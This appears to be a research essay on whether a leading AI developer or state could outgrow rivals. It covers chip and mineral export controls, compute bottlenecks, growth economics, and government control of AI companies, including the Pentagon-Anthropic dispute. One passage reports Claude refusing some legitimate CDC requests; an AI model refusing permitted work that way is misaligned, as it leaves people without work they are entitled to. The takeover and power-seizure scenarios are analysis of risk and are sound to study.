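Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the US Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16, 2026, on chip sales to foreign data centres that rent out computing power. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), the rule covers sites that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in countries under a US arms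 embargo, including China, Iran and Russia.

Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) lists five more countries for which sellers will need licences: Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. News reports differ on when the rule took effect. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) later reported that it took effect on November 19.

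American officials disagree about how strictly to limit chip exports to China, and a change of policy could quickly undo much of the limits' effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. The US government can therefore decide how far behind Chinese developers fall in hardware. The leading American developers benefit from that decision but do not control it, and the government could restrict their chip supplies too.

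A developer can also benefit from a shortage by reserving most of the available memory or packaging years ahead, which leaves less for its rivals. If the leader did this, the supplier would strengthen it without intending to. The supplier's owners would have little reason to object, since the leader would probably pay the most.

### China's controls on minerals

China has used its own chokepoints in return. It began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for tighter American controls on chip technology. China restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, and widened those controls in October. After Presidents Trump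 and Xi met later that month, China suspended many of the measures for a year.

China has since extended the suspensions, but only briefly. Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reported the extension for rare earths on November 9, 2026. On November 24, China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials until January 27, 2027. The broader trade truce expires on January 10. Exporters still need licences, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that China still bans exports of such goods to the US military or for military purposes. That ban could matter if an AI leader tried to turn its technology into weapons.

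The controls gave China bargaining power, but they did not stop the United States from tightening its chip rules during the truce. They did not visibly slow AI either. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Stockpiles and purchases through other countries may have softened the effect, so a longer, better enforced ban could do more harm.

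Using a chokepoint also encourages other countries to find ways around it. Akimitsu lists new gallium recovery projects started in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States since China introduced its export controls in 2023. The American controls likewise give China a strong reason to develop its own chipmaking machines. That will probably take longer, because building a lithography machine is much harder than recovering gallium at an existing refinery.

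### How quickly would a cut-off work?

If a developer with 20% of the world's AI computing capacity stopped receiving new chips while total capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, its share would fall to 11% after six months, 6% after a year and less than 2% after two. The decline may now be a little slower, because the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). If total capacity grew at that rate, the developer would have 8% after a year.

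Throughout this time, the developer could keep running its models and improving its software on the chips it already had. In a six-month intelligence explosion, it would lose less than half of its share of computing power before the contest was over, but the same cut-off could end its lead if it needed several years to build robots and factories. A state that wanted to stop a fast-moving leader would have to deny it chips well before the danger was obvious.

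### Substitutes and stockpiles

A manufacturer that loses access to a mineral can sometimes use another. Batteries without cobalt took more than 55% of the electric vehicle battery market in 2025, up from about 10% in 2020. Rare-earth magnets are much harder to replace, because ferrite, a common alternative, has only about a tenth of their magnetic strength. Manufacturers usually respond to scarcity by using less of the material in the same product. The US Department of Energy estimates that if prices doubled, some magnets would contain about 43% less of the costly heavy rare earths. Switching materials can also deepen dependence on China, which makes 91% to 94% of battery-grade synthetic graphite, about the same as its share of natural graphite processing.

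Stockpiles work well for minerals that the world uses in small quantities. About ten railway wagons could carry a year's world output of gallium, so a large country could store several years' supply. Stockpiling AI chips is less useful because newer ones soon make them obsolete. A stockpile also can't support rapid growth for long, since each doubling of production uses it up twice as fast.

An industrial explosion would strain mineral supplies much more than today's data centres do. The world's 980 million tonnes of copper reserves would last about 43 years at the current rate of mining. If output doubled every year, copper reserves would run out in the sixth year and rare-earth reserves in the eighth. Reserves include only what companies can extract profitably today, so higher prices and better machines would enlarge them. Even so, a country trying to outgrow the rest of the world would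 soon need ore from places such as Chile and Congo, whose governments could demand a high price if they could defend their mines.

### Better algorithms

More efficient algorithms let a developer do more with the chips it has. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms had contributed the most to recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that this count includes the later stages of training. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than that.

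Training runs of that size are within China's reach. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so hardware equivalent to 81,000 H100s running at a third of full speed would complete 10^26 operations in about six weeks. If Horinger's chips could sustain that rate together, this one site could train a model with as much computation as most of the year's Claude models used. For the model to be as good, the Chinese developer would also have to match Anthropic's algorithms. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

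Finding better algorithms also takes computing power, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli uses a model much like Cotra's in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), with software progress proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45. If AI increased a company's research labour tenfold but the company got no more chips, progress would become about 3.5 times as fast. With ten times the chips as well, it would become ten times as fast. Tadepalli argues that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, well below METR's guess of 80%, because much of the acceleration comes from extra computing for experiments.

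Some algorithms also save little compute until a developer trains a very large model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Davidson guesses that this makes an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips only slightly less likely. Better algorithms therefore reduce the limits that chip supply places on developers, but don't remove them. A developer with few chips might train a strong model, but it can test fewer ideas and run fewer copies.

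### What would nanofactories need?

A nanofactory could replace many scarce materials with carbon, which is plentiful. Carbon structures could replace structural steel, and some carbon nanotubes conduct electricity well enough to replace copper wires. Drexler's *Nanosystems* describes tiny electrostatic motors that need no rare-earth magnets. The atmosphere alone contains about 900 billion tonnes of carbon, enough for a one-kilogram factory to double 49 times, though limits on energy and heat would stop the growth long before that.

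Getting carbon from air takes a lot of energy, however. Separating it from the oxygen in carbon dioxide takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, a third of the energy Freitas assumed for the manufacturing itself. The owner would do better to start with natural gas, oil or plants, if someone would sell them.

Other elements would remain scarce, because a machine that rearranges atoms cannot turn one element into another. A nanofactory could build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but its owner would still need to find uranium. Seawater contains about three milligrams of uranium per tonne, so collecting one tonne would mean filtering some 300 million tonnes of water. Cheap machines might make that practical, but they would need a lot of energy and access to the sea.

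Gallium would be much easier to get. It is about as common in the Earth's crust as lead, and the main obstacle is the lack of equipment to recover it. A nanofactory could make that equipment cheaply, so China would lose its refining advantage over anyone who had a nanofactory. Everyone else would then depend on the nanofactory's owner, who could refuse to sell the refining equipment or the nanofactory itself.

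## Would slow or unautomated steps hold the leader back?

Steps that AI cannot speed up would probably delay the economic effects of AI by years, but most of them would delay the leader's rivals too. If a new drug needs a year of trials, a company that starts three months before its competitors still finishes three months before them. A slow step lets rivals catch up only if it slows the leader more than them, or if it limits how much anyone can gain from better AI. Governments can also exempt themselves from some of the rules that slow companies.

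### How a weak link limits output

A restaurant with one oven can't serve many more meals if a robot chops its vegetables a thousand times faster. Chopping and baking are complements, because the restaurant needs both and more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Economists call the oven a weak link. The elasticity of substitution, σ, can measure how easily machines replace workers, or how easily extra output from some tasks makes up for a shortage from others. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1.

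Suppose AI speeds up tasks that have a weight of 0.9 in the economy, while the other tasks have a weight of 0.1. Let *a* be the output of the automated tasks and *h* the output of the others, both starting at 1. Total output is

*Y* = [0.9 × *a*^(1 − 1/σ) + 0.1 × *h*^(1 − 1/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

If σ is 0.5, this simplifies to *Y* = 1/(0.9/*a* + 0.1/*h*). A tenfold rise in *a* then multiplies total output by only 1/(0.09 + 0.1), or about 5.3. A thousandfold rise multiplies it by 9.9, and even an infinite rise would multiply it by only 10.

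The limit depends heavily on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output after a tenfold gain in the automated tasks | Output after an infinite gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 7.2 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 | 7.9 times | No limit |

The limit also depends on how many tasks remain unautomated. If σ is 0.5, automating half of the remaining tasks would raise the limit from 10 times to 20 times, and automating all of them would remove it.

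These figures apply when the number of people working on the remaining tasks stays the same. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) instead assume that people whose jobs AI has taken move to those tasks. Ten times as many people then do the last tenth of the work, and the limit at σ = 0.5 rises from 10 times to 100 times. The extra workers help if the weak link is a shortage of nurses or electricians, since other people can train for those jobs, but not if it is an oven or a year-long trial.

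As automated goods get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their money on everything else. In the example, the unautomated tasks account for 10% of spending at first and 53% after the tenfold gain. The economist Benjamin Jones, reviewing a 2021 report by Davidson, points to farming. One farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine in 2018, yet farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of per cent. An AI leader could similarly excel at things that no longer cost much, while whoever controlled the remaining tasks could charge it a high price.

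### What growth economists disagree about

Some of the evidence for weak links comes from the history of computing. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient because the laws of thermodynamics limit them. Economic growth did not accelerate despite the faster computers. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes a similar estimate by Charles Jones, one of the three, that an ordinary desktop computer has 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

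In Aghion and colleagues' mathematical models, growth can stay steady if AI automates a fixed share of the remaining tasks every year, and workers can still earn about two-thirds of all income even when they do very few of the tasks. If AI automates all of research, growth can accelerate without limit, unless new ideas become too hard to find. Aghion and colleagues point out that AI might improve the search for ideas without changing what there is to find.

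Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, quantify the argument with American data from 1950 to 2023. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when each was automated. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from a third to 81%. Machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth, even with the same improvements in their machines.

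Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and estimate that mental work makes up roughly a third of the economy's work. If AI did all of that third with infinite productivity, total output would rise by only 18%. In their simulations, American growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and simulated output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

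The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, and Jones and Tonetti call this part of their method "heroic". If the true pace of automation in private business was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' minimum advantage over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The simulations also base their speed on past technologies, but an AI leader might automate tasks much faster than the computer industry ever did. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model, by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

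Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% a year. They examine nine reasons why AI might not cause it, using standard growth models and published estimates of quantities such as savings, land and energy use. They judge five of the reasons unlikely to prevent explosive growth and the other four very unlikely. Several unlikely obstacles can still add up, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AGI arrives.

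Much of the disagreement is about the value of σ. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti reply that such estimates are too high for this purpose, because they include firms' ability to automate more tasks. They also point out that computers' share of business income has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% while computing power has grown enormously, which is what we would expect if σ were low. But even if σ were 0.3, moving people to the last unautomated tenth of tasks would raise the limit on output from 2.7 times to 27 times. The argument that AI will have little economic effect therefore depends on people being slow to change jobs, or on the weak links being something other than a shortage of workers.

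Benjamin Jones considers 30% annual growth very unlikely. At that rate, incomes would grow about 700-fold in 25 years, and people would have to replace almost all their equipment repeatedly. Davidson replied that output could grow 100-fold without any new kind of infrastructure if everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year. AI could quickly supply the medical advice, teaching and entertainment in that consumption, but the houses would still need to be built.

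### Which steps would stay slow?

The need for experiments is the most fundamental obstacle to faster science. Benjamin Jones argues that many theories can fit the same facts, so even a brilliant AI would need new data to choose between them. If it needed a bigger particle collider, it would have to wait for one to be built, which took about ten years for the Large Hadron Collider.

How much this matters again depends on how easily mental labour can replace physical inputs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* models research effort as (mental labour)^0.7 × (physical inputs)^0.3, because labour accounts for about 70% of American research spending. If AI increased mental labour a thousandfold and physical inputs stayed the same, effort would rise 126-fold. This formula assumes that σ is 1; with σ at 0.5 and the same weights, effort would rise only 3.3-fold. Simulations and better-chosen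 experiments would raise σ, but fields differ widely in how much they depend on experiments, from mathematics, which needs no laboratory, to ageing research, which may have to wait for mice to grow old.

Medicine shows how little time faster design can save. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but the United States did not authorize the vaccine until December. Trials take time because researchers have to wait for people to catch a disease, recover from it or develop side effects. AI could recruit patients faster and predict some failures, but observing a drug's effects after five years would still take five years.

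Weapons also need tests, since an army that relies on an untested weapon may lose a war if the weapon fails. Governments accept more of that risk in wartime. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design in a full explosion, and dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki 24 days after the only test of that design. Testing therefore does less to slow a desperate or reckless leader, except where a single failure would bring nuclear retaliation.

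Construction faces both physical and legal delays. Ordinary concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength, and workers usually can't install equipment until the building can support it. Most long delays have other causes, such as permits, lawsuits, late parts and waits for grid connections like those that hold up data centres. The United States built the Pentagon in 16 months during the Second World War, so a determined government with enough labour can build very quickly.

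Robots could supply that labour, but there are too few of them. Factories worldwide installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.7 million in use, compared with more than three billion human workers. Even if the number doubled every year, it would take nearly ten years for robots to outnumber workers. One robot can do the work of several people in some jobs, but most of today's robots can only repeat a few movements, so the number of robots is a poor measure of how much work they could take over.

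The amount of land is a distant limit. Erdil and Besiroglu report that people have built on about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for the built area to grow more than sixtyfold. But farmers, residents and governments already use or claim most of the rest, so the difficulty is getting permission to use it.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that governments could slow AI by restricting large training runs, requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals, or limiting the use of copyrighted data. They doubt that such rules would last for decades everywhere, because breaking them would be so profitable. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s to protect its industrial lead, but smugglers defeated the bans. Benjamin Jones gives more weight to resistance from people who lose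 from change. Aeroplane owners and pilots, for example, would fight any technology that made their planes or skills worthless, and governments already struggle with such conflicts at ordinary rates of growth.

Some tasks may also stay unautomated because customers prefer people to do them. Fans still watch human chess champions decades after computers surpassed them, and many patients will want a human therapist. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on human work for 5% to 10% of today's economic tasks, which would still let output grow thousands of times over. They note that such preferences would limit economic output without limiting energy use, chip production or military strength. A leader that wanted power more than sales could therefore ignore these preferences.

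Somebody also has to check what AI produces. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls human verification the ultimate weak link, because even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that is human oversight could hold back the economy. In the worked example, a weight of 1% would limit the gain to 100-fold at σ = 0.5, which is still large. If AI is less trustworthy, people will have to keep more of the work. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if people kept a quarter of it and σ were a third, output would rise about eightfold. Over ten years, that is growth of 23% a year, too slow to meet their definition of explosive growth.

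### Weak links inside AI research

AI research can avoid most of these obstacles because software needs no patients, concrete or building permits, but it still needs computing time for experiments. Cotra's estimate of how far AI has sped up research at Anthropic assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and computing is 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

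Whitfill and Wu looked at how much more computing power per employee these companies used as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. Their data implied a σ of 2.58, which would mean that extra researchers could largely make up for scarce chips, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully. But models also grew during those years, so testing an idea on a nearly full-sized model took more and more computing power. When they counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ fell to about zero. If σ is that low, a million AI researchers without extra chips would make no more progress than the existing staff.

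Neither result is reliable, because there are only 27 data points and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The main question is whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. If they can, a software intelligence explosion on existing chips is plausible.

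Research tasks that AI can't do would also slow the leader. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), progress on a fixed number of chips keeps accelerating only if AI improves fast enough in two ways. It has to take over more kinds of research task, or the people doing the rest will slow progress. It also has to do each task with less computing power, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

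Tadepalli measures each kind of improvement by what a doubling of cumulative research effort achieves. A score above 1 means that each doubling yields more than enough improvement to supply the effort for the next. Taking over new tasks scores 3.45, based largely on METR's time horizons, while efficiency scores only 1.07. Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both scores exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 draws, though Tadepalli warns that this share is not a probability. Efficiency had the lower score in 80% of the draws.

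The estimate assumes that AI's efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year. If even half (on a logarithmic scale) of the 13-fold annual fall in costs that Roodman and Bye found came from better software rather than cheaper hardware or price competition, the efficiency score would be about 1.5. However, the model leaves out computing time for experiments, the obstacle that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure, so even efficient AI researchers could have to wait for their results.

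### Would the bottleneck slow everyone or only the leader?

A delay that is the same for everyone preserves the leader's head start, but a shared limit on output can almost erase its advantage in output. In the worked example, suppose the leader becomes 1,000 times as productive as before at the automated tasks and its rival becomes 500 times as productive. With the same weak link holding both back, their total outputs are 9.9 and 9.8 times the original level, a difference of only about 1%.

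This near-equality could end abruptly. If the leader also became 1,000 times as productive at the last tasks, its output would rise to 1,000 while the rival's stayed at 9.8. The leader would then produce as much in three months as the rival could in about 25 years, although building the necessary machines would make the change more gradual. Removing the weak link would therefore be the most valuable discovery the leader could make, and a small measured lead offers little reassurance while that link remains.

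The obstacles differ in whom they slow and in how much a government could do about them:

| Slow step | Whom it slows | What a government could do for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Physical experiments | Everyone who needs new data | Pay for many experiments at once, but not shorten each one |
| Clinical trials | Everyone, but most where regulators are strict | Approve treatments early and accept the danger |
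| Weapons tests | Every army | Deploy weapons with little testing |
| Construction | Everyone, but most where permits are slow | Waive permits and direct workers to the site |
| Robot supply | Mainly countries that have to import robots | Requisition robots already in the country |
| Land | Whoever is expanding fastest | Take land and override planning rules |
| Rules on AI | Only developers who have to obey them | Exempt its own projects |
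| Customers who prefer people | Companies that sell to them | Ignore them when making weapons |
| Human checking | Whoever is most careful | Drop its own checks |
| Computing time for AI research | Mainly developers with fewer chips | Take computing power from other users |

The steps that could slow the leader alone are mostly human choices, such as laws, permits and safety checks. If people had to review every important decision at an American developer but not at a Chinese rival, the rival could catch up without better technology. The reverse could happen if China's rules were stricter. A shortage of robots could also slow the leader alone. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so an American leader in AI might have too few robots for its software to operate, and a Chinese rival with slightly worse software might build factories faster. A shortage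 of land would slow the leader first, because the leader would need more of it, but only after the leader had grown very large.

The delays a government can waive are mostly legal requirements. In August 2020 Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine before completing large trials, which saved months of waiting but left doctors without good evidence that it worked. A private company that did the same could lose its licence, and its managers could go to prison. A developer that needs land, power lines or permission to test weapons therefore needs a government's help, however good its AI is. Exemptions that speed up a friendly government's project could also remove checks by inspectors and courts, who would otherwise notice an attempt to seize power.

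Weak links would do less to slow a leader that wanted to harm its rivals instead of outproducing them. Charles Jones warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may also make its dangers arrive sooner. An attacker can disrupt a chain by breaking one link, while growth requires improving nearly all of them. A state with superhuman hackers could shut down a rival's payment system or the factory that makes an essential part long before its own economy had grown.

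## Would the owners be firms or governments?

Companies own the most capable AI in the United States and China, and they will probably keep owning it while governments gain more control over who may use it and when developers may release it. A state would be most likely to take over a company outright in a severe crisis. During 2026 the US government tried to punish Anthropic for limiting the military's use of its models, temporarily restricted one of the company's products, and discussed taking shares in AI companies. The government also kept relying on those companies because no government agency had built a comparable model.

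### Ownership, authority and command

Different people or institutions can own an AI system, have authority over it and command it. The owner has legal title to the system and can collect the profits. Authority is the legal right to decide what people may use the system for and when its developer may release it. Command is the practical ability to make the system act or stop, and it belongs to whoever holds the model's weights, the chips that run it and the passwords. For example, a company might own a model that the government has forbidden it to release, while a few engineers could still copy the model or give it orders.

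Command matters most in a fast-moving crisis, because a court or board of directors may need weeks to respond. Given more time, people with authority can usually regain command by dismissing the engineers or sending the police, unless the engineers' AI is strong enough to stop them.

| Precedent | Owner | Legal authority | Day-to-day command |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company after 1784 | Private shareholders | The company's directors, supervised by a government board | Company officials and officers in India |
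| US nuclear weapons production from 1947 | Federal government | Atomic Energy Commission, under the president and Congress | Mostly universities and companies under contract |
| AT&T until 1984 | Private shareholders | AT&T's directors, within limits set by regulators and courts | AT&T's managers |

The East India Company began in 1600 as a trading company with a royal charter. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it used the money to build an army that reached about 200,000 soldiers in the early 1800s, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. Letters between London and India took months, so officials in India could start wars before anyone in London could object. Parliament tightened its control by setting up a supervisory board in 1784, ending most of the company's trading monopoly in 1813, and transferring its Indian territories to the Crown in 1858 after a large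 rebellion. By then the company had ruled millions of people for over 90 years, largely because the British government was too far away to supervise it. An AI company might similarly escape supervision if its technology advanced faster than officials could follow.

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the standard example of state ownership. A 1946 law gave the government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that made it, and the commission took over the Manhattan Project's facilities in January 1947. The University of California still ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford. The government had paid for the whole industry and was its only important customer, so it had no private owners to buy out. By contrast, private investors have paid for most AI development, and businesses and consumers buy most of the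 products.

The US government repeatedly changed what AT&T could do without ever buying it. AT&T ran most American telephone lines as a private monopoly and accepted price regulation in return. The government took control of the network for a year from August 1918, but shareholders kept their property and AT&T's managers kept running the system. In 1956 the government made the company license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, and in 1984 a legal settlement split off its local telephone companies.

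### The case for firms

A government would need an enormous amount of money to buy the leading developers. At its first-day valuation, Anthropic alone would cost about as much as Congress approves each year for defence and all other discretionary programmes. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. A president who tried to take over a developer without a vote in Congress might also lose in court, as Harry Truman did in 1952 after seizing steel mills during the Korean War. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, adds that a takeover would raise difficult questions about liability, patents and competition law.

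Researchers could also resign after a takeover. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Researchers would have less leverage if AI did most of the research.

Government procedures are slow compared with AI progress. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for the security clearance it needed to support secret projects. At the doubling time METR reported in November 2026, the length of tasks that models can complete would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. A state-owned developer that worked at the Pentagon's pace could fall behind private rivals at home and abroad.

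Governments may also come to depend on companies for defence. Cotra expects every country's armed forces to eventually rely wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run forces. A general could not then just cancel the contract of a developer whose models the army needed. But a government that depends on a supplier has a strong reason to take control of it, so this dependence could help a company for a few years and then lead to its nationalization.

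### The case for states

A state can arrest a company's executives, occupy its offices and disconnect its data centres, and an AI company normally has no way to resist. The company also needs the state's permission to build, connect to the grid, hire foreign researchers and export advanced technology. A developer could copy a model to another country within hours, but it would still need chips there, and the US government controls many chip exports. Legislatures can change the laws that protect companies, or tax away their profits.

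A government that seized a data centre by force would control its computers but might not know how to improve the models on them. It would have to keep the developer's staff willing to work, replace them with AI, or accept slower progress. A government that waited until a company had far better weapons than its own might be unable to seize the company's assets at all.

A government therefore has the advantage as long as it can see that a company is becoming dangerous and act before the company can defend itself. That would be easier during a slow build-up of robots and factories than during a secret intelligence explosion.

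### Control without ownership

Soft nationalization means growing government control over privately owned AI companies without a formal takeover. A government can require developers to report large training runs, put inspectors in their offices, license each new model or approve their largest customers. It can also place its own people in charge, as the United States did with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, while private investors kept shares in both. These measures appeal to officials because they could meet most national security needs at far less cost than buying the industry.

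The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will increase its control in stages. It would first seek information through reports on training runs, tests of new models and disclosure of large computing clusters. It would then require its approval for some activities, such as releasing model weights or selling powerful hacking tools. After that, it would bring developers into its own operations, with secret projects, secure buildings and first claim on their chips. It would seriously consider a formal takeover only if all these steps failed or a crisis occurred.

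The first stage had begun by 2023, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results. The Cairo Review suggests four events that could move the United States further along: a model with obviously dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learned about too late, heavy military dependence on private models, or a Chinese breakthrough.

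Much of this would also be ordinary regulation. Aviation officials can inspect and ground aircraft without the government owning the manufacturers. An agency that can only block a dangerous release gains little power of its own, but one that can tell a developer what to build and for whom, all in secret, could use the developer's AI against its opponents without owning any of the company.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

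The most serious test so far began in July 2025, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked that autumn for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control, and that lawmakers hadn't written surveillance law with AI in mind.

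On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain and stop government bodies and their partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

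Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to the military. A formal designation followed on March 3. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcements, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

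Losing the contract would have done Anthropic little harm. It was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.2% of the company's nearly $47 billion in annualized revenue by May. The ban on contractors was a much greater threat, because many large companies that buy or resell Claude also work for the Pentagon. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. A government can therefore put far more pressure on a developer by restricting the developer's customers than by canceling a contract.

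Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic, so two courts heard the case. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also blocked Trump's ban across federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors. The government had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and was discussing the use of its newer Mythos model. Lin considered this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

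The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, declined to suspend the other designation on April 8, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) records. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to exclude a company that refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The judges accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation.

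Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (November 20, 2026), Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

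The Pentagon could still keep Anthropic out of military contracts, but it could not enforce the wider bans. Nobody in the case disputed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. The courts were deciding how severely the government may punish a supplier that refuses, which matters to every other developer considering doing the same.

The case also showed that the customer controls an AI model once its developer delivers it. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or technically enforce its two prohibitions, which existed only in the contract. The government conceded that Anthropic had no backdoor into the deployed system. The Pentagon could have broken the contract, and Anthropic might never have found out.

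Anthropic's remaining influence came from how it had trained Claude. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. A developer can therefore restrict a customer through the model's behaviour as well as by contract. Governments dislike this because a refusal could ruin a legitimate operation, but refusals might also stop an AI-enabled coup.

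### The June order and the restriction on Fable 5

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, stresses that the order was a request and that Trump had earlier abandoned a reportedly stronger version. According to the Cairo Review, the order rejected a licensing system but gave officials early access to models for classified tests. Companies still had the legal right to decide when to release their models.

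In practice, developers may have had less choice. Some executives reportedly believed that the government expected early access and regular consultation, whether or not the law required it, and all of them had seen what happened to Anthropic. But a developer that submitted to the review while a rival ignored it would delay its product by about a month, a third of a three-month lead, although it could keep using the model internally.

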